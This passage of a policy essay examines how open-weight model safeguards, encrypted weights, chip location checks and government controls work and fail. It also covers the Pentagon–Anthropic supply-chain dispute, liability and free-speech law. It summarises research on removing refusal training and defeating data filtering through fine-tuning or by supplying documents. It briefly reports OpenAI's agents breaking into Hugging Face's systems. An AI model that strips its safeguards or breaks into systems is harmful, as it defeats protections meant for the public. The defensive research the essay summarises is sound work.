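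The same methods can remove restrictions required by any government. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about Chinese politics. China's refusal standard therefore governs Chinese chatbots offered to the public in China, but not downloaded copies of the model used elsewhere.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

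A developer can try to avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used harmless but closely related facts as a stand-in for that knowledge.

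Their filter began with a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 biology documents. Texts that contained at least two keywords made up about 8% of the main training set, and the strictest version of the filter deleted all of them. A milder version also used a small classifier to review the flagged texts in the last stage of training and put back those that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

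The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects, and no better than guessing on one of the two main biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could remove such safeguards without meaning to.

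Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the biology documents used in the attack and the related tests. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though a state weapons laboratory may already have it.

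Instead of retraining the model, an attacker can give it the missing documents along with the question. The filtered models used such documents about as well as the unfiltered one did. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, blocked this attack when it was not combined with fine-tuning. No combination of defences withstood both attacks together. This weakness may matter less than it appears to, because someone who already has the documents gets less extra help from a model.

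Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. Filtering is probably a poor way to remove hacking skills too, since much of the material that teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to write software. The biology results come from multiple-choice tests of small models that could not hold a conversation, so they don't establish how well filtering would work on a leading model.

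A government that wanted to require filtering of training data would have to act before training started, because it could not add the protection to a published model. Inspectors would need access to the training data to check that the developer had complied.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers have also tried to make safeguards hard to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes little progress. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps or more.

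Later tests were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues report that two other groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison partly because it was expensive and delicate to use.

Such methods had been hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with special defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that defences built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. The paper proposes a training method that reduces the success of both kinds of attack, but the same weakness could affect any safeguard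 that hides knowledge without removing it.

A law requiring "tamper-resistant" weights would be hard to apply. A model could pass a test against known attacks and fail against a new one a month later, when the developer could no longer recall the weights.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer could instead distribute the weights in encrypted form. To run the model, the user's server would start in a protected mode that prevents even its owner from reading the memory. The hardware would send a key server an attestation, which is a signed record of the device's identity and the software it has loaded. If the signature was genuine and the software was the approved version, including any filters, the key server would send a decryption key that only that device could open. The device would decrypt the weights inside its protected memory and give the user only the model's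 answers. If the key expired after a month, the developer could withdraw the model by refusing to renew the key.

The user would have to trust whoever runs the key server not to cut off lawful customers. The developer would have to trust the chipmaker's signing keys, the approved software and the hardware's resistance to physical attack. That resistance is doubtful. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. Nvidia's protected mode relies on such processors.

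A leak of model weights would also do more damage than a leak in chip tracking, where a smuggler has to extract a separate key from every chip. Someone who extracts one readable copy of the weights can publish it, which makes the model an ordinary open-weight model.

Encrypted weights would suit a bank or a ministry that wants to keep its data on its own machines. They would be much less useful to researchers, who need to examine and change a model's internal workings, and users would still depend on the developer.

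### Shutdown requirements and export rules

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered new models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text defined this as stopping the training, and stopping the model and its derivatives if they were "controlled by a developer". The bill therefore did not require a developer to switch off copies on other people's computers.

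Other parts of the bill could still have discouraged open releases. A developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or enable critical harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had altered, as long as the amount of fine-tuning stayed under a limit. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, noted that the bill did not target open models but could affect them significantly, because it made developers liable instead of regulating later uses.

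*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) found a similar problem in an earlier version of the bill, arguing that lawmakers had confused deploying a model in a service with releasing its weights. It concluded that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models, and that correcting the mistake would block all large open-source ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The best-known open models support his point about size. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about one-seventeenth of the bill's threshold.

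BIS's January 2025 rule on weights, which it never enforced and has since withdrawn, used the same threshold but controlled only closed models. An American company might therefore have needed a licence to copy a model's weights to one data centre abroad, but not to publish them worldwide. The exemption made sense because a licence cannot protect a file that anyone can download. But it meant the rule could only slow the spread of models whose developers already wanted to keep them secret.

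A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company could shut down the model on its own servers, but it could not stop copies that others had already downloaded.

Blocking a dangerous release in advance would work better for open weights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would give the government this power. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and a revised FRONTIER Act also includes a blocking power. Emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act would be available almost immediately, but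 most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

The White House's voluntary review of leading models currently leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Tech Policy Press argues for including them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its likely uses would determine how openly a developer could release it. Because nobody can reverse a release, the tests would have to cover the model with its safeguards removed as well as the version the developer intends to publish.

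### Models from another country

Even a perfect American rule would leave Chinese models available, and Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. In the newest measurement for cybersecurity, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those whose questions are private.

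| Measurement | What it covers | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

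The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers tune their models to questions they have seen, so the smaller figures may overstate open models' abilities. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. It warned that its 2026 result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. CAISI's full assessment still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

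If the gap stays near six months, open models will match today's best closed ones about a year before most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect, even if Congress passed it immediately. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and that time is already valuable. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

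A government still has some influence over the use of foreign models within its borders. Many people use open models through a cloud company instead of running them themselves, and a law could require that company to check accounts and filter requests. It could also order websites to remove the model files. Neither measure would affect a person who had already downloaded the model or could get it from a site abroad.

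Congress has also considered competing with Chinese models instead of restricting them. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security, on the condition that they publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This might give American rules more influence over which open models people use, but it would increase the number of models that nobody can withdraw.

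### What users gain from open weights

Users of open weights can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change. When the US government's June 2026 order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, customers abroad lost it within hours. No such order could have switched off a model they had already downloaded. Researchers benefit too, because some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

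Open models also tend to lower prices, since any company with suitable servers can offer them. AISI estimated that one long test of hacking ability cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Lower prices make this kind of work more affordable both for a small hospital testing its own network and for a criminal attacking one.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from downloadable models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, called this overstated and pointed out that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot.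 His argument is stronger for biology than for software, because a company can often fix a program within days but nobody can strengthen human immunity that quickly.

The case for openness is therefore strongest for models whose worst uses would do limited damage, which is probably still most models. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because a developer that delays release by mistake can still publish the weights later, but it can't recall them once they are out.

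### How long each restriction lasts

| Restriction | After the weights are public | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks, filters and monitoring | Hosts can add their own, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out | Ends at once for self-hosted copies |
| Licence terms | Still bind those who accept them, but are hard to enforce, as Meta found with Llama | Indefinitely on paper |
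| Refusal training | Works until someone removes it | Minutes to hours of work |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes some attacks harder | Varies by attack, with no reliable minimum |
| Filtered training data | The model still lacks the material | At least 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in small models, but no time if the user supplies the documents |
| Encrypted weights | The developer can still refuse a key | Until one readable copy leaks |
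| Controls on chips | Publication makes no difference to them | As long as the hardware resists tampering |

The times in the table are for a user who wants to remove the restriction. Most people use a model as they find it, so ordinary refusals can still stop a teenager acting on impulse or an employee who doesn't realise a request is illegal. California's rule that developers must revoke the licence of a company that disables image marking also works best against businesses that want to stay within the law. Against determined users, filtering the training data is the most durable protection developers can currently build into openly published weights, but it covers only the subjects they thought to leave out.

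## Who controls the mechanism, and who answers for its mistakes?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them. Most other built-in controls leave somebody with power over a product a customer is already using. That power worries buyers even if nobody has abused it, and governments that buy such products have begun to treat it as a security threat.

### China's questions to Nvidia

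On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in its H20 chip, designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but gave no technical evidence that the H20 had any. Within a week, Nvidia said publicly that its chips did not and should not contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

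Transformer reports that the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, seems to have added to the regulator's suspicion. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wants to rely less on foreign chips. Talk of backdoors and talk of tracking both made foreign customers trust Nvidia less.

Nvidia did accept one kind of remote feature, software features "controlled by the user," which it said are not hardware backdoors in a statement quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Nvidia's own location tool now only partly fits that description, because foreign neoclouds install and run it themselves but Nvidia has announced that they are required to.

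### Does a location check make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, objected to the 2025 version of the bill on security grounds. It argued that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature might locate chips in American military systems. If the feature could also disable a chip, the attacker might shut those systems down. Older chips could keep their flaws even after the rules changed, and wary buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. The group also cited the Clipper chip as a warning against building weaknesses into technology to help law enforcement.

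The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that a timing check only measures how long a chip takes to respond. It does not read the owner's models or data, and it cannot slow or stop the chip. Data-centre operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about its workload than a location accurate to about 50 miles.

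The group's answer about timing checks is good, but it overstates what the bill guarantees. The group says the bill forbids kill switches, but the bill just doesn't direct Commerce to require them. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Any added software can also contain a flaw, even if it only answers a timed message.

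The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), which defends the bill of the same name, notes that a firmware update could in principle let Nvidia locate chips it has already sold. A company that can add a location check to a chip abroad might later come under pressure to send a more harmful update. Owners can refuse updates, but they would then miss security fixes. Manufacturers have this power with or without the Act. Publishing the location software's code would help, because owners could then check what each version does.

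The U.S. House of Representatives text from June 2026 addresses some of these concerns. The Commerce Department would have to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing stronger mechanisms, and explain how the rules would work in countries with strict privacy or data-storage laws. It could also recommend looser export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. Supporters think this would attract more buyers than tracking would drive away. Both sides are making predictions, but buyers had limited alternatives when Transformer compared the chips, because Chinese ones still lagged far behind Nvidia's.

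### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has raised a similar suspicion about an American supplier. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

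The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he would label it a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that the company was essential to national security. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

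Anthropic's restrictions were only legal terms. The company could not see the military's prompts or enforce the two bans technically, and once a model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off. The government worried partly about later versions, and Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that the company could alter its models' weights and guardrails. He also cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

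Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
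| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Acceptable, because the need was urgent and Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The government acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the district court's reading of the narrower law. The majority held that the definition in the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

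Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the 2018 law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive interference. Otherwise, the Pentagon could threaten the next supplier with the same label whenever it wanted better terms. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

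Thayer (2026) supports the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a tool will work. But the military depends on the later versions of any model it buys, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. A contract could address much of the concern by requiring advance testing and guaranteeing continued use of an approved version.

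Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal the August ruling too.

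The September majority's reasoning creates a problem for American export policy. If a supplier's ability to restrict a product is a risk regardless of the supplier's motives, China can make the same argument about Nvidia, and so can friendly governments that buy American chips. A mandate that gave American companies more power over products abroad would strengthen that argument.

### How often would an alarm be wrong?

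Even a trustworthy operator will sometimes accuse the wrong customer. Suppose companies have exported 1,000,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them (1%). A location check that catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 990,000 would produce 9,000 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so about 65% of its alarms would be true. It would also miss 1,000 diverted chips.

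These rates are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how common smuggling is. In the table, the check stays the same and only the share of chips smugglers have diverted changes.

| Chips diverted | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 4,750 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |

A check's alarms will therefore become less reliable if it deters smugglers or if investigators recover the chips it finds. If they recover the 9,000 chips found in the first round, only 1,000 diverted chips will remain, and about 85% of the next round's alarms will be false.

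Frequent checks add to the problem. If the check runs every week and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a lawful chip at least once in a year is

1 − 0.995^52 ≈ 23%.

If a weekly check wrongly flagged 0.5% of 990,000 lawful chips each time, and the errors were independent, about 227,000 of those chips would be flagged at least once in a year. Real errors would not be fully independent. A chip on an indirect internet route might fail every week, while a broken landmark server might flag thousands of chips at once. In the extreme case where the same 0.5% failed every week, the check would flag only 4,950 lawful chips all year, but repeating it would never clear them.

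Automatic shutdowns would make these errors seriously disruptive. A company training a model on 1,000 lawful chips would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in a given week, again assuming independent errors. Losing one chip can interrupt the whole job. If the chips served a hospital, an interruption could hurt patients.

An alarm should therefore lead to an inquiry, and the first step can be automatic. A second independent check would reduce 4,950 false alarms a week to about 25 and still catch 8,100 of the diverted chips. Without that check, reviewing the false alarms at two hours each would occupy almost 250 full-time investigators. If a chip fails both checks, the owner could explain a repair or a network fault, and an inspector could have the chip sign a challenge on site. BIS could hold back the owner's next shipment during the inquiry, which would limit the damage from smuggling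 without switching off equipment already in use.

Speed matters more when a control could prevent immediate, irreversible harm. A filter for nerve agent instructions has to block them before anyone can investigate the request. But blocking one answer harms a lawful user much less than disabling a computer, and a person can review the decision afterwards.

### Who pays when a control fails?

US law more readily punishes companies for letting a prohibited user through than for blocking a lawful one. Under the June text, any violation of the chip-security rules would count as a violation of the 2018 export-control law. A chip designer that ignored the rules could face penalties, as could a cloud provider that concealed a failed check it had to report. A designer that properly installed an approved mechanism would not automatically be liable for every chip the mechanism missed. Model developers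 face more risk because they can be civilly liable for an unlawful export even if they were not at fault.

The lawful owner of a wrongly disabled chip would have fewer remedies. Sales and cloud contracts usually cap the damages a customer can claim. American courts also generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses from a defective product if it injured nobody and damaged no other property. A hospital patient injured by the shutdown might therefore have a case, while a start-up that lost a month of training might recover only what its contract allowed.

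Suing the government is harder still. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits, but not over decisions that involve policy discretion. Owners can demand compensation when the government takes their property, but courts seldom treat restrictions on foreign trade as takings. In *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996), a federal appeals court refused compensation to companies that had lost their permits to import Chinese arms.

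A mandate that requires a specific technique could leave nobody liable for its mistakes. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some design-defect claims if the government had approved precise specifications. A chipmaker might seek similar protection if the Commerce Department had dictated its location software, though courts have not settled whether the defence covers products sold to private customers. If the chipmaker succeeded and the government was immune, the chip's owner would bear the whole loss.

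European law has moved towards strict liability for software. EU countries had until December 9, 2026, to adopt a directive that treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data. But only individuals can claim compensation, so the directive would not help a company whose chips stopped working.

A fairer rule would make whoever could have prevented the mistake pay for it. The chip designer would pay for faulty signing software, the cloud provider for closing the wrong account, and the developer for a carelessly set filter. The state would pay when it ordered the wrong block. A statute would probably have to create the state's duty to pay and set a modest fixed payment, because a small company cannot spend years proving its lost profits. If companies faced penalties only for missed violations, they would have a good reason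 to block too much.

### Notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Compensating users who are wrongly blocked is a poor substitute for quickly restoring their access. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the Northern District of California ruling. A small laboratory can't count on the attention a federal health agency gets, so it needs a formal way to have its access restored.

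Notice should come before a restriction takes effect, unless a warning would let a smuggler hide the evidence. It should give reasons specific enough for the recipient to respond to. A chip's owner would need the serial number, the reply time and the limit the chip failed to meet. For a model, the government might have to withhold details of a dangerous technique, but it could still give the developer a confidential summary.

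An appeal needs a deadline and a decision-maker who was not involved in the original dispute. The Pentagon's rules required its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment before a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. BIS's general regulations let people appeal many of its decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who heads the bureau.

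Independent auditors could test the accuracy of a location check by placing chips at known sites, including some outside their permitted area, and counting the errors. They could test a model's filter with a fixed set of lawful and prohibited requests. Publishing the error rates by country would show whether the system treated some customers unfairly, for example because their country's internet connections were slow. Auditors should keep some test questions secret, because publishing them all would make cheating easier.

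The table compares the June text of the Chip Security Act with that month's order on Anthropic's models.

| | Chip Security Act, June text | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public comment on the proposed rule; time to verify or repair before any required report of a failed check | 90 minutes to comply |
| Reasons | Reports to Congress about the methods, but none for individual owners | No details of the security concern |
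| Appeal | No route of its own | None reported |
| Independent audit | None required, though Commerce must study reliability and tampering | None reported |
| Published error rates | None required | None reported |
| Compensation | None | None reported |

The Act is better on notice, because companies could comment before the rules took effect and repair a fault before it was reported as a violation. It is much weaker on appeals. The June text adopts section 1762 of the 2018 export-control law, which exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. Judge Rita Lin relied on that statute, among other grounds, when she set aside the Pentagon's designation in August. A chip owner could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

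The text also adopts the export law's confidentiality rules, which keep much of the information from licence applications and enforcement out of public view. Congress could still require Commerce to publish the total numbers of alarms, confirmed diversions and mistakes without naming customers.

### Is voluntary review a licence in practice?

The government's current review of advanced models lacks the published rules that a licensing system normally has, although it can affect when a company releases a model. An executive order of June 2, 2026, invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The review focuses on hacking abilities and other national-security concerns. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit.

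A company risks sudden export controls if it declines to take part, and may risk them even if it does. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic previewed Fable 5 for the government and worked with officials to reduce the risks, yet the Commerce Department restricted the model within days of its release. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis in Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

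The government had not published the review's procedures, standards or definitions by late June, according to HSF Kramer. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore cannot tell in advance which abilities will cause a delay, or whether officials treat all developers alike.

The administration presents the framework as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping American companies in the lead. A strong argument for it is speed. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used software that researchers had missed for decades, and a few weeks' warning could let defenders fix such flaws before attackers could find them. Congress might need years to write a licensing law, and the technical criteria could be out of date by the time it passed. Officials also have reason to keep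 some tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them.

These reasons justify withholding test questions and details of vulnerabilities, but not hiding which models need review, who decides, how long a decision can take or how to contest it. A formal licence would be more burdensome on paper, but it could give companies a decision, with reasons, by a set deadline. Under the present arrangement, a developer may wait for approval with no official refusal to challenge.

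### Code as speech

A mandate could require a company to write certain code or forbid it from publishing certain code. In the United States, either can raise a question under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main cases come from the 1990s dispute over encryption exports.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was protected expression, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the export licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials too much discretion and did not guarantee a prompt decision or court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government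 relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding precedent.

Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is speech, but said the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does. The court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) applied that distinction to a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. Under the court's test, such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

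A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would probably face the same test. The developer's claim might be weaker than Bernstein's, since people can read source code but learn little from reading billions of weights. But researchers study and modify weights to communicate scientific results, and a ban would stop them from sharing those results in their most useful form. A licensing system for weights would be easier to defend if it had the deadlines and court review that the encryption rules lacked.

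The law is less settled on whether the government can force a company to write code. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to create software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and the government dropped its request, so no court ruled on the argument. A chip's location check expresses little more than a signed reply to a timed message, so a court would probably treat a requirement to include one as ordinary product regulation.

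Rules on marking AI content require companies to communicate something, so they come closer to regulating traditional speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising to prevent deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that lenient standard to notices about abortion that California required from pregnancy centres opposed to abortion. An "AI-generated" label looks more like the disclosures allowed under *Zauderer*, though a company might object if the law also made it call its product dangerous.

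Mandatory refusals are hardest to defend when they depend on the content of an answer. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social networks engage in expression when they choose which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether this would hold if a company left the choice to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Other courts may disagree, and users could claim a right to receive the information. A rule against generating child sexual abuse images would have strong support in existing law, but a rule like China's, which makes chatbots avoid criticism of the state, would almost certainly fail in an American court if the court treated the output as speech.
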